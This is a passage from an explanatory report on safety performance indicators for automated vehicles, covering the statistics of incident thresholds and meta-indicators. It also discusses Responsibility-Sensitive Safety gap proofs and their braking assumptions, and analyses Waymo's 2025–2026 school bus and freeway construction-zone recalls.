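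Two incidents in 50 million km is a rate of four per 100 million, four times the budget. Yet about one fleet in eleven would record at least that many by bad luck alone. A developer could avoid most of these false alarms by setting the threshold at three incidents, but it would then miss more fleets that really are over budget:

| True rate per 100 million km | Expected incidents in 50 million km | Chance of two or more | Chance of three or more |
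|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (on budget) | 0.5 | 9% | 1.4% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 44% | 19% |
| 10 | 5 | 96% | 88% |

With a threshold of three, a fleet three times as dangerous as the safety case allows would go undetected about four times out of five. Repeated checks also make false alarms more likely again. If the developer applies the threshold to ten successive stretches of 50 million km, a fleet exactly as dangerous as the safety case allows has a 13% chance of at least one violation.

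So a crossed threshold is evidence against a statistical claim. How confident the developer should remain depends on the numbers and on what it had reason to believe beforehand. Suppose the fleet is either exactly on budget or has five times the permitted rate. Three incidents in 50 million km are about 17 times as likely in the second case. If the developer was 90% sure the fleet was on budget, it should now be only 35% sure. If it had strong independent evidence and was 99% sure, it should still be 85% sure. Edge Case Research's *Quantitative fault tree analysis (qFTA) for autonomous systems* (2024) is more cautious than the 2021 definition and describes the claim behind a violated SPI as "potentially invalid".

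A developer need not wait for certainty before it acts. A 15% chance that the fleet is five times too dangerous may be a good reason to restrict it while engineers investigate.

The absence of violations is also weak evidence at first. On the day the fleet enters service it has had no incidents, so the SPI is satisfied, although nobody has learned anything. To support the budget at 95% confidence, the fleet needs to drive far enough that a rate above the budget would produce a clean record no more than 5% of the time:

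e^(−distance / 100 million km) = 0.05, so distance ≈ 300 million km

A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive 200 km a day would take about four years to cover the required distance of roughly 300 million km. If one incident occurs, the requirement rises to about 474 million km. Developers should therefore report an SPI for a rare event together with its exposure, the number of kilometres over which they counted events.

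The 95% describes how severely the test would have challenged an unsafe vehicle, as Zhao and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. It is easy to misread as a 95% probability that the vehicle meets the budget. Calculating that probability requires saying how likely each possible rate was before the test, as in the example of the developer who was 90% sure. Zhao and colleagues warn that when there have been few or no failures, the answer is very sensitive to those starting assumptions.

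Counting near misses tests the claim much sooner. If the threshold is one near miss per million km and the true rate is three, the fleet would have about nine in its first 3 million km, where the developer expected three. At the threshold rate, nine or more would occur only about 0.4% of the time. This is a strong practical argument for leading indicators, provided that near misses really do predict the type of crash the claim covers.

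### Confidence that rises and falls

Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, try to replace the verdict of true or false with a degree of confidence. Their example is software that detects traffic cones. In tests before deployment, the software found 2,334 cones and missed 106. Herd and Heinemann convert these counts into a belief of 0.956 that the claim about its performance is true, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of less than 0.001. They then add some uncertainty by hand, because the test data may not represent the road well.

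During a drive, the SPI covers ten video frames at a time. A frame counts as a violation if the software misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. Ten frames without a violation raise belief in the claim a little. Any violation lowers it at once, by more than an ordinary statistical update would, because Herd and Heinemann consider a prompt warning more important than an exact probability.

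Unlike the simple definition, their method accounts for the fact that ten good frames leave more uncertainty than ten thousand. However, they tested it only in simulation, where the computer knows every cone's position. A real car would have to estimate its own misses. The method also assumes that successive groups of frames are independent, which is doubtful when the same badly placed cone is in view for several seconds. The result is best read as a warning signal, since the method deliberately departs from standard probability.

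### What the indicators can miss

The most thorough published criticism of SPIs comes from Ratiu and colleagues, who support their use. They work at CARIAD (Volkswagen's software company), another Volkswagen subsidiary and universities in Stuttgart and Munich. They wrote out the argument a developer implicitly makes when it relies on SPIs to keep a safety case valid, then looked for ways the argument could fail. They list eleven such "challenge claims", which fall into three groups.

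Four of them concern coverage. A claim can be false while its SPI stays true, because the SPI measures only some of the ways the claim could fail. For instance, a camera may miss 1% of pedestrians overall but 20% of those in wheelchairs, and an SPI that allows an overall miss rate of up to 2% would not show this. A large safety case also has too many claims for a developer to attach an SPI to each. Ratiu and colleagues add that nobody can guarantee in advance that the leading indicators will predict losses well enough. Their broadest challenge is that there may be no sufficient set of SPIs for an open and changing world.

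Another four problems concern analysis. Engineers may have too little time between a warning and a loss, or may not find the cause of a violation. Correlations between violations may not reveal an important change in the vehicle or its surroundings. The fleet's other data may be too plentiful or too patchy to help improve the SPIs.

The remaining three concern the response. It may come too late or have no effect, the revised SPIs may be no better than the old ones, and restrictions on the fleet may not prevent losses.

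Ratiu and colleagues do not claim to refute these challenges. They propose instead to watch for signs that one of them has come true, using eight further indicators that they call meta-SPIs:

| Meta-SPI | Concerns | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Coverage | A loss occurs without any violation of the SPIs on lower-level claims |
| 2 | Coverage | An SPI on a higher-level claim is false while all those below it are true |
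| 3 | Analysis | An SPI is violated again before engineers have finished analysing its earlier violations |
| 4 | Analysis | Engineers find no conclusive cause for a violation |
| 5 | Analysis | Lower-level violations continue, and the data give no insight into why |
| 6 | Response | The same SPI is violated again after a fix |
| 7 | Response | Higher-level violations still come as a surprise after an update of the SPIs |
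| 8 | Response | Violations continue after the operator has restricted the fleet |

The first meta-SPI is the simplest. If a shuttle hits a pedestrian after the SPIs for missed detections, braking distance and software faults all stayed within their limits, the developer either was not measuring the cause or had set a threshold too loosely. The developer should then look for the missing indicator as well as fixing the immediate fault. Because this meta-SPI needs a loss to trigger it, it is a lagging indicator. The second meta-SPI can give an earlier warning if, for example, the higher-level claim concerns near misses.

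Statistical noise also affects these two meta-SPIs. Herd and Heinemann note that Ratiu and colleagues assume an argument in which every SPI violation refutes its claim. If two incidents in 50 million km are bad luck, the top-level SPI will be false while all the lower ones are correctly true. The second meta-SPI would then indicate a gap in coverage that may not exist.

The third meta-SPI detects a backlog. If violations of the same SPI arrive faster than engineers can analyse them, Ratiu and colleagues conclude that the safety organisation is saturated and that the developer must take contingency measures immediately. A growing fleet could cause this even if the vehicles do not change. A team that needs five days to analyse each violation can keep up if one arrives every eight days on average, but it will fall behind if the fleet quadruples and one arrives every two days.

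Taken literally, though, this meta-SPI would often raise a false alarm. If violations come at random, once every eight days on average, there is a 46% chance that the next one will arrive within the five days the analysis takes, even though the team would still be keeping up over the year. A developer would probably need to set a threshold on the length of the backlog, and would then face the same trade-off between false alarms and missed problems as with any other SPI.

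Ratiu and colleagues (2024) left validation of the meta-SPIs to future work, and no field test seems to have appeared since. Three of them have continued with a related problem. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) describes software trained to grade a language model's challenges to safety cases, such as the objection that nobody has analysed how a radar system works internally. The data came from an earlier study in which two safety experts had graded the same challenges by hand. The experts gave the reasoning the same grade in 42 of 75 challenges to the safety case of an adaptive cruise control, which is no better than chance. If experts disagree this much about which objections are good, they may also disagree about which gaps in a set of SPIs matter.

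Even with the meta-SPIs, a developer can learn that its indicators were inadequate only after they have missed a problem, so the main difficulty remains. The meta-SPIs would still help make sure that somebody asks why the indicators missed it.

### When conditions change

All of these calculations assume that the future will resemble the past. In a mailing-list discussion quoted in Chambers's *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), Lorenzo Strigini of City St George's, University of London, explains that inferring safety from accident-free driving requires the vehicle and the way people use it to stay the same, including its surroundings and the pattern of driving. He agrees with Koopman that this assumption is normally wrong.

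Strigini still finds the calculation useful because it gives the best case. If a developer's record would be too short even with everything held constant, it is certainly too short in reality. He and Bev Littlewood made this argument about airliners in 1993. Engineers who want to claim with high confidence that an aircraft's accident probability is below one in a billion per hour gain almost no additional confidence from the hours flown before certification.

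Another participant in the discussion, Derek Jones, objected to a RAND Corporation calculation that 100 test cars driving day and night would need about 400 years to cover 8.8 billion miles. He pointed out that 100,000 cars driving for an hour a day on 250 days a year would cover the same distance in only 14 years. Strigini replied that RAND had asked how to show that a vehicle is safe enough for mass use, and a fleet of 100,000 cars is already in mass use.

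Les Chambers, a systems engineer, goes further, arguing that every changed line of code or neural-network parameter invalidates claims based on safe operating hours. He cites a single bad firewall rule that caused a worldwide outage at the internet company Cloudflare in July 2019. If he is right, only the distance driven since the last software change counts. The fleet of 1,000 cars that drive 200 km a day covers about 6 million km between monthly updates. Even if an update made the cars ten times as dangerous as the budget allows, the fleet would have a 55% chance of reaching the next update without an incident.

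Even a small software change can have a large effect, so the developer needs a reason to carry old data over. But discarding all earlier data seems too strict, since most updates leave most of the software unchanged. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) works out how much old data should count when the vehicle stays the same but its surroundings change. In its example, a vehicle has driven in a city in winter and will now drive there in summer. An assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous, because adverse situations make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving.

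The safety claim is that the vehicle fails in no more than 1 in 1,000 driving scenarios. For each season, the assessor starts 80% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. Many starting beliefs fit these statements, and the method uses the one that gives the lowest final confidence in the claim. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, that confidence is about 84%. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the earlier winter raises it to about 90%, the same increase that roughly 120 more summer scenarios would give.

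Further winter data would add little, because it can't remove the assessor's doubt about whether summer is as safe. The method does not yet cover changes to the vehicle's software, which Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave to future work. The failure rate in the example is far higher than one incident in 100 million km. The 90% is a judgement that could be wrong, for instance if summer brings crowds of cyclists and the assessor forgot to count them as adverse. The developer could check part of this judgement by making the 9% an SPI and measuring how often its vehicles meet adverse situations once summer begins.

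## A proved safe distance and the road it assumes: Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Researchers at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance systems, argued for proving safety mathematically because it is difficult to show by distance driven. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed a target of one fatality per billion hours of driving, a thousandth of the rate they gave for human drivers. They estimated that a developer would have to drive about 30 billion miles to support a claim of meeting that target and, like Chambers, thought that any change to the planning software would mean driving the miles again.

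Their alternative, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), is a set of driving rules with proofs. It aims to ensure that the car never causes a crash, given certain assumptions about how other people drive. RSS does not guarantee that the car will never be in a crash, since a car boxed in on a motorway can do nothing if the car beside it swerves into it. The simplest rule is not to hit the car in front.

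### The minimum gap

Two cars drive in the same direction in a single lane. According to RSS, the gap between them is safe if it is larger than:

d = v_r × ρ + ½ × a × ρ² + (v_r + a × ρ)² / (2 × b) − v_f² / (2 × B)

The terms are:

- v_r and v_f, the speeds of the follower (rear car) and the leader (front car)
- ρ, the follower's response time, which is the delay before it starts to brake
- a, the follower's maximum acceleration during the response time, because in the worst case it was speeding up
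- b, the follower's minimum braking, meaning the deceleration it can be relied on to reach
- B, the leader's maximum braking

The first two terms give the distance the follower covers before it brakes. The third is its braking distance, and the last is the leader's braking distance. If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) when the leader brakes at 8 m/s². The follower takes 0.5 seconds to respond, accelerating at up to 2 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 6 m/s². It covers at most 15.25 m before braking and 80.1 m while braking. The leader stops within 56.25 m, so the minimum gap is about 39 m.

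The formula compares only where the two cars stop, so the proof must also rule out an earlier collision. It does this by assuming that the follower brakes less hard than the leader. After the two cars reach the same speed, the leader is slower, and the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or when both cars have stopped, and the formula covers the second case.

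To extend this to a whole drive, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues define a "proper response". When the gap becomes unsafe, the follower has the response time to react. It must then brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped, and it may not set off again while the gap is unsafe. No collision can happen while the gap is safe, and the formula rules one out during the response. Each response ends with the follower at a safe distance or stopped, so the same argument applies to the next one. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about systems combining software decisions with continuous motion, to confirm the result for travel along a lane.

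### Ice, hills and better brakes

Suppose the follower is on ice and can brake at only 3 m/s², while the leader is on a clear stretch and can still brake at 8 m/s². The follower's braking distance doubles to about 160 m, and the minimum gap becomes 119 m, so a follower that keeps the 39 m gap is 80 m too close. If the leader brakes as hard as it can, the follower hits it about 3.5 seconds later, when the leader has almost stopped and the follower is still travelling at 79 km/h. The proof is still correct, but it assumed the follower could brake at 6 m/s².

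The danger in this example comes from the difference in how hard the two cars can brake. If the leader were on the same ice and could also brake at only 3 m/s², the minimum gap would be about 25 m, which is less than on the dry road.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye knew that the proof depended on its parameters. They write that there might be an accident if the leader brakes harder than B, and that the values could differ on wet roads, ice and snow. A developer can't solve this by choosing a very large B, because the follower would then have to treat every car ahead as if it were standing still, which in the example would mean a gap of 95 m on a dry road. The researchers argue that regulators should set the values, since these determine what a driver may assume about everyone else.

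*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) examines how well the assumptions hold on real roads. Intel, which used RSS in its test fleet with Mobileye, supported the research. Braking depends on the friction between tyres and road and on how hard the car presses down on the road. On a downhill slope the car presses down less, and gravity also pulls it forward. A friction coefficient of 0.7 allows about 6.9 m/s² of braking on the flat but only 5.9 m/s² on a 10% descent, slightly less than the 6 m/s² assumed above. With a coefficient of 0.1, as on slick ice, the brakes on that hill could only cancel gravity, and a moving car would never stop. Bends reduce braking too, because the tyres use some of their grip to turn the car.

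The follower may also have worn or wet brakes, and the leader may have better ones than expected. Manufacturers design few cars to brake harder than 1 g (9.8 m/s²), but owners can fit stronger brakes or grippier tyres. The grip under each car can also differ from the average for the road. In one of Koopman and colleagues' examples, the leader brakes on a cleared track through the snow while the follower, slightly to one side, is on ice. Other events violate the assumptions outright, such as a boulder that falls onto the road and stops the leader instantly, or a lorry that spills its load of slime eels.

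They also found that the formula fails when the follower has the better brakes. Suppose the same two cars are travelling at 30 m/s, but the follower brakes at 8 m/s² and the leader at 5 m/s². The follower needs less distance to stop, so the formula gives a minimum gap of zero. But the follower is faster for the first second or so after the leader brakes, and it gains about 2.9 m before its better brakes take effect. If it started 1 m behind, it would hit the leader, even though its calculated stopping point is well behind the leader's. Koopman and colleagues add a second calculation for this case. The original proof is still valid because it assumes that the follower brakes less hard, but a developer who copied only the formula could easily miss this condition.

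### Dividing the domain into micro-ODDs

A single worst-case gap for the whole ODD would make the car almost useless. Koopman and colleagues calculated minimum gaps for two cars at 25 m/s (90 km/h) under different combinations of braking ability. The results ranged from 1.4 m to 727 m. A follower that can brake at 0.6 g or more needs 40.5 m behind a leader that brakes at no more than 1 g, but a follower that can rely on only 0.05 g needs 695 m.

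They propose dividing the ODD into many smaller parts called micro-ODDs. One might cover flat, dry roads and another might cover steep, icy hills. Each has its own limits on quantities such as braking, and the developer proves a safe gap for the worst case within those limits. The vehicle then switches between micro-ODDs as conditions change. One or more defensive micro-ODDs cover conditions outside the ODD, and in most of these the vehicle would do something like come to a stop.

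Each proof then holds for a stated range of conditions, and the uncertainty is now whether the vehicle has selected the right micro-ODD. Koopman and colleagues want the vehicle to choose using prior expectations as well as direct measurements. In freezing temperatures after rain, it should switch to a micro-ODD with patches of ice even if it hasn't seen any, and it should slow down before a bridge, where ice forms first. They leave the mathematics of these transitions to future work.

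The vehicle has to switch early because opening a gap takes time. In the example at 30 m/s, suppose the follower detects ice ahead and slows to 28 m/s. At that speed it needs a gap of 98 m if it can brake at only 3 m/s². Widening the gap from 39 m to 98 m at 2 m/s takes about 30 seconds, during which the follower travels more than 800 m. Slowing down more sharply would be quicker, but a vehicle that detects ice only when its tyres are already on it will be too close to the leader whatever it does.

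### IEEE 2846: which assumptions to state

The standards association IEEE has tried to make developers state such assumptions. Its *Standard for Assumptions in Safety-Related Models for Automated Driving Systems* (2022), or IEEE 2846, lists a minimum set of assumptions about other road users that models like RSS must take into account. Slides from shortly before publication (IEEE, 2022) define behaviour as reasonably foreseeable if it is technically possible and has "a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". The standard covers common driving situations and lists the quantities that need a limit in each. For a vehicle following another, the slides list an upper limit on the leader's braking, which is B in the RSS formula. If there is also a vehicle behind, the list includes that vehicle's response time, maximum acceleration and minimum braking.

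The slides name these limits but give no values. They mention one that already existed in German regulation, under which an automated lane-keeping system may assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s². Using that value instead of 8 m/s² would raise the minimum gap in the example from 39 m to 50 m. Alternatively, *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal, 2023) follows the standard's method to extract limits from a traffic dataset. Such limits depend on which behaviour the data include. In the literature that the IEEE working group reviewed, maximum pedestrian speed ranged from 1.8 m/s for people walking in a laboratory to 12.4 m/s for running jaywalkers.

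IEEE's *Recommended Practice for the Application of Assumptions on Reasonably Foreseeable Behavior* (2025) gives guidance on how to choose values, update them as a situation develops and validate the choice. A 2025 amendment to the standard adds more situations. IEEE's *Overview of 2023 Projects* (2023) listed merging lanes and lane changes among those planned.

IEEE 2846 would not have exposed the false assumption in the ice example, because the standard covers assumptions about other road users and this one was about the follower's own braking. The working group's web page, IEEE's *VT/ITS/ADS Behavioral Safety*, also excludes errors of perception and prediction from the standard's scope. *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024) notes that the standard does not specify how the ODD should affect the assumptions. A developer therefore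 still needs something like UL 4600 to connect the braking limit to the weather.

Two vehicles that both follow IEEE 2846 may also be unsafe together, as *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* (2026) notes. Suppose one developer assumes that the car ahead will brake at no more than 8 m/s², and another builds a car that brakes at 9 m/s². In the 30 m/s example, the first developer's car would drive about 6 m too close behind the second's.

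### Testing the assumptions with SPIs

A developer that relied on the RSS formula could attach an SPI to each of its main assumptions. The thresholds in this table are invented:

| Claim | Measurement | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle can brake at 6 m/s² or more | Deceleration in emergency stops and brake tests | Below 6 m/s² in at most 1 test in 10,000 |
| Vehicles ahead brake at no more than 8 m/s² | Peak deceleration of the vehicle ahead, from radar | Above 8 m/s² in at most 1 hard stop in 1,000 |
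| The vehicle responds within 0.5 seconds | Delay between the leader's braking and its own | Longer in at most 1 response in 100,000 |
| The vehicle keeps the minimum gap | Gap violations not caused by another driver cutting in | At most 1 per 10,000 km |

The last SPI could easily miss unsafe gaps. If the vehicle calculates the minimum gap using the assumed braking of 6 m/s², it will record no violation on ice as long as it stays 39 m behind the leader. To find these cases, the developer would have to recalculate the gaps afterwards using the braking that was actually available. Comparing measured with assumed braking is therefore the more important test.

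It is also the harder one to carry out. Slowing gently at 2 m/s² shows only that a car can brake at least that hard. Emergency stops reveal more, but they are rare. Koopman and colleagues suggest that the vehicle could occasionally test its brakes to check that their performance has not changed, though they say this needs much more work. Even frequent tests could miss a short patch of ice. The lead car's braking limit is also hard to observe, because most drivers never brake as hard as their cars can.

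A failed assumption doesn't always lead to a crash. Suppose the follower's braking is below 6 m/s² on 1 km in every 1,000, and a leader makes an emergency stop once per 100,000 km. If weak braking and emergency stops are independent, they coincide once in 100 million km. But drivers may well brake hard when they see ice or a skidding car. If emergency stops are ten times as common on slippery stretches, the two coincide about once in 10 million km. The developer should therefore also measure how often weak braking and emergency stops occur together.

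The proof shows how speed, braking and response time together determine a safe gap, so field data are needed only to measure how often its assumptions fail. A fleet can learn this from far fewer kilometres than it would need to estimate its crash rate. Data on tyres, roads and other drivers also remain useful after an update to the planning software, provided that the update doesn't change the gap check, the response time or where the vehicles drive. This partly answers the objection that every software change invalidates all earlier evidence.

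The combined claim is still only statistical, since the data can show that ice is rare on a route but not that the next bend is free of it. It also covers only one type of crash, and it depends on the vehicle detecting the car ahead and measuring its distance and speed correctly. In their survey, Li and colleagues gave only 8.5% of their assumption labels to sensing and perception, against 53.8% to modelling.

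### Monitoring a proved component

Developers can also check some assumptions during the drive. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes a design in which the ordinary driving software controls the car as long as the RSS gap is safe. If the gap becomes unsafe, a simpler controller takes over and carries out the proper response. The proof then has to cover only the simpler controller and the switch, even if the ordinary software is too complex to verify. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) uses a related method called ModelPlex, which derives a runtime check from a proved model. The check compares the state before and after each decision with what the model permits, so it works even if a neural network made the decision.

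The most detailed recent test is Ishii's *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026). Ishii studied the part of Autoware, an open-source driving software package, that steers and accelerates the vehicle along a planned path, and proved two properties of a simplified model. First, the vehicle stays within a narrow band around the arc to its next target point and has the right speed whenever it arrives. Second, from any such position with the target still ahead, some sequence of control commands will get it there. The proofs require, among other things, that acceleration stays within set limits and that enough distance remains to reach the target speed.

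Ishii then ran 163 driving tasks on a map of Shinjuku, Tokyo, in two simulators, a simple one and a more realistic one called AWSIM. He divided the recordings into short stretches and checked whether the assumptions of the proof held in each. With a tolerance of 0.2 m in position and 0.8 m/s in speed, the results were:

| Result | Simple simulator | AWSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions held, target reached | 83.9% | 77.3% |
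| Assumptions held, target missed | 0% | 0% |
| Assumptions failed on the way, target reached | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| Assumptions failed on the way, target missed | 5.7% | 10.3% |
| Starting conditions not met | 9.4% | 11.2% |

The vehicle never missed its target while the assumptions held. This is partly an experimental finding, because the proof shows only that suitable commands exist, not that Autoware will issue them. The simple simulator produced more than 2,200 stretches in which the assumptions held. If these were independent, zero misses would support a miss rate below about 1 in 700 at 95% confidence, but the stretches can overlap, so the evidence is weaker. When the assumptions failed before the vehicle reached its target, it usually missed, which suggests that the monitor would raise few false alarms.

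The proof did not apply to about one stretch in six in the simple simulator and nearly one in four in AWSIM. As with the RSS parameters, a stricter guarantee applies less often. When Ishii tightened the position tolerance to 0.05 m, the assumptions held and the vehicle reached its target in only 63.9% of stretches in the simple simulator and 43.7% in AWSIM.

The monitoring took place after the drives, although Ishii says it is light enough to run during them. His proof covers following a path, not avoiding other cars, and all the drives were simulated. Seven tasks in the simple simulator and 19 in AWSIM produced no logs because planning or control had failed, so the percentages exclude them. AWSIM runs tended to fail on sharper bends than is typical in city driving, so the data may omit some of the drives in which the assumptions were least likely to hold.

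## Waymo's school bus and construction zone recalls, 2025 to 2026

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis. By October 2025 they were covering about two million miles a week, according to the *ODI Resume* (2025) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. Over the next eight months Waymo recalled its software twice, first because the taxis had driven past stopped school buses and then because they had entered closed freeway lanes. Similar incidents occurred after each fix.

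Waymo's two recall reports do not mention UL 4600, so readers have to use Waymo's account of how the vehicles should have behaved to infer which safety claims the incidents contradicted.

### School buses

All 50 US states require vehicles to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). Waymo's vehicles also had features that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. Waymo explains in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how its vehicles predicted what other road users would do. After that change, a Waymo that had stopped for a school bus could determine that it was in the bus's way and drive on.

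The features had existed before August without causing this behaviour. This supports Chambers's objection that a software change can invalidate earlier evidence, since thousands of safe encounters with the old software would not have revealed the new fault.

The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. Waymo dates the first known case to 22 September, when its field monitoring detected a vehicle that slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then proceeded while the stop arm was still out. On the same day in Atlanta, a Waymo with no safety operator stopped beside a school bus, then drove round the front of it and past students getting off. The recall report does not say whether these were the same event. According to ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?*, Waymo said the vehicle in Atlanta had approached from an angle where the lights and stop sign were not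 visible. NHTSA opened an inquiry on 17 October after finding a media report about the Atlanta incident.

In October Waymo's engineers investigated a rise in the rate of such passes and found the fault. The company's Field Safety Committee ordered a software fix on 30 October, and all affected vehicles received it between 5 and 17 November. Waymo decided on a recall on 2 December and filed it on 10 December. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles.

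Waymo vehicles kept illegally passing school buses in Austin, Texas, where cameras on the buses film such violations. The Austin school district wrote to NHTSA that it had documented 19 passes by Waymo vehicles. Five of them came after a letter of 5 November in which Waymo assured the district about software updates, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* (2025). Some of those five cars may still have been waiting for the update, but that cannot explain a pass on 1 December. The bus had been standing with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute, the district's police chief told Fox Business (*US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*, 2025). Further violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January brought the district's count to 24, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents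 concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* (2026).

The pass on 12 January had a different cause. The preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an empty Waymo that correctly stopped for a bus on the other side of the road. It then sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Correcting the software's predictions could not have prevented this. UL 4600 counts remote services as part of the item, so a safety case would need a separate claim about how reliable the assistants' answers are, with its own SPI.

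The August software release probably does not explain all the earlier passes either. Waymo linked only 12 citations to the fault, the first on 25 September, while Austin had been counting passes since the first week of classes in August. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta's schools recorded nine violations between May 2025 and late January. Any in the spring came before the release.

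### Whether the school bus fix worked

Austin's early figures are too small to show how much the update helped. The district recorded 19 passes in roughly 13 weeks before the rollout ended, and five in the eight weeks after it. If holidays took up three of those eight weeks, the rate fell from about 1.5 passes per school week to one. But if the update had made no difference, there would still have been about a 30% chance that five or fewer of the 24 passes fell in the later period. (This ignores any growth in Waymo's Austin fleet, which would make the update look better.)

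On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents it had identified came after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The fix may still have helped, because the faulty software was in wide use for only about two months and NHTSA may have counted incidents over a much longer period afterwards. Comparing the two periods would require the number of stopped school buses that Waymos met in each.

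Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. At Austin's earlier rate of about one pass per school week, the chance of ten school weeks without a pass would be about 1 in 22,000. If the cameras and police kept working as before, something had improved. The November 2025 update had not been enough, so the improvement could have come from later changes to the software or to remote assistance.

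These incidents contradicted the claim that a Waymo stays stopped until the bus turns off its lights and retracts its stop arm. The buses were almost certainly inside Waymo's ODD. The 12 January incident happened in daylight and clear weather, on a dry street with a 35 mph limit. Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, called the September incident an "edge case", according to Ethan Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*. But Blad quotes Waymo's chief safety officer as saying that its vehicles safely navigate thousands of school bus encounters every week. Excluding school buses from the ODD would have meant keeping the taxis off ordinary streets at certain hours.

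### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix on 12 November 2025. At a press event the week before, one of its engineering directors said that construction and police activity can be different on freeways, so the company was already aware of both hazards that later caused problems.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo reports that the first failures occurred in Phoenix, where one vehicle on 11 April 2026 and five more on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo's Field Safety Committee began meeting on 20 April and restricted freeway driving until the company had improved the vehicles' awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven Waymos in the Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. The software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given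 too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. The committee restricted freeway driving again on 19 May.

On 8 June, Waymo decided to recall 3,871 vehicles. The new software recognised construction zones better, gave them higher priority and slowed the vehicle when it might be in one. Waymo also changed how it tracked planned closures. It began to resume freeway driving on 25 June.

On 5 November 2026 three Waymos entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned driverless Waymos from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026)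 reports that the DMV noted the incidents had happened despite corrective actions after May. Waymo then suspended freeway service in its other markets.

Here the claim was that the vehicles recognise closed freeway lanes and stay out of them. Open freeways were inside the ODD, so a vehicle approaching a closure was still inside it. The closed lanes were presumably outside the ODD, although Waymo's report does not use that term. If so, these were ODD exits, and the Phoenix cases resemble UL's example of a repaved road, in which the boundary moves and the vehicle does not detect the change. Waymo narrowed the ODD by suspending freeway rides until the vehicles could detect that boundary.

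Waymos can also respond inadequately to hazards they have detected. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a third recall, for Waymos that detected a possibly impassable flooded lane on a higher-speed road and slowed down but did not stop.

### Who noticed and how long the response took

| Incident | Who noticed, where known | Response | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| School bus pass, 22 September 2025 | Waymo's field monitoring | Fix complete on 17 November | 56 |
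| Atlanta school bus pass, 22 September 2025 | News media, then NHTSA | NHTSA inquiry on 17 October | 25 |
| School bus pass after the fix, 1 December 2025 | Austin school district | NTSB investigation on 23 January | 53 |
| Phoenix closure, 11 April 2026 | Not stated | Waymo's safety committee meets on 20 April | 9 |
| Bay Area closures, 18 May 2026 | Not stated | Waymo restricts freeway driving on 19 May | 1 |
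| Burlingame closure, 5 November 2026 | Not stated | California's freeway ban on 11 November | 6 |

Waymo found the August fault through its own data when a rising rate of illegal passes led its engineers to the cause, which is how an SPI should work. But the Austin school district's count starts before Waymo's first known case, because the district counted every illegal pass and Waymo counted only those caused by that fault.

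The bus cameras were also independent of Waymo's software. If a car does not recognise a stop arm, or a remote assistant tells it that no signals are active, its own log may show an ordinary drive past a parked bus. An SPI calculated from that log would miss the violation. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo how it had first learned of each incident, whether the vehicle had been inside its ODD, and how often each vehicle had met a stopped school bus.

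In the construction zone case, Waymo took its cars off freeways until it had a remedy, but in the school bus case it kept them on Austin's streets during school runs. On 20 November the school district asked Waymo to stop driving at those hours until it could guarantee compliance, and the district says the company refused. At two million miles a week, the fleet would have driven about 16 million miles in the 56 days between the first known case and the end of the rollout. A pause during school runs would have avoided only a small part of that driving, but it would have covered the hours when children were getting on and off buses.

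### How a good average can hide a false claim

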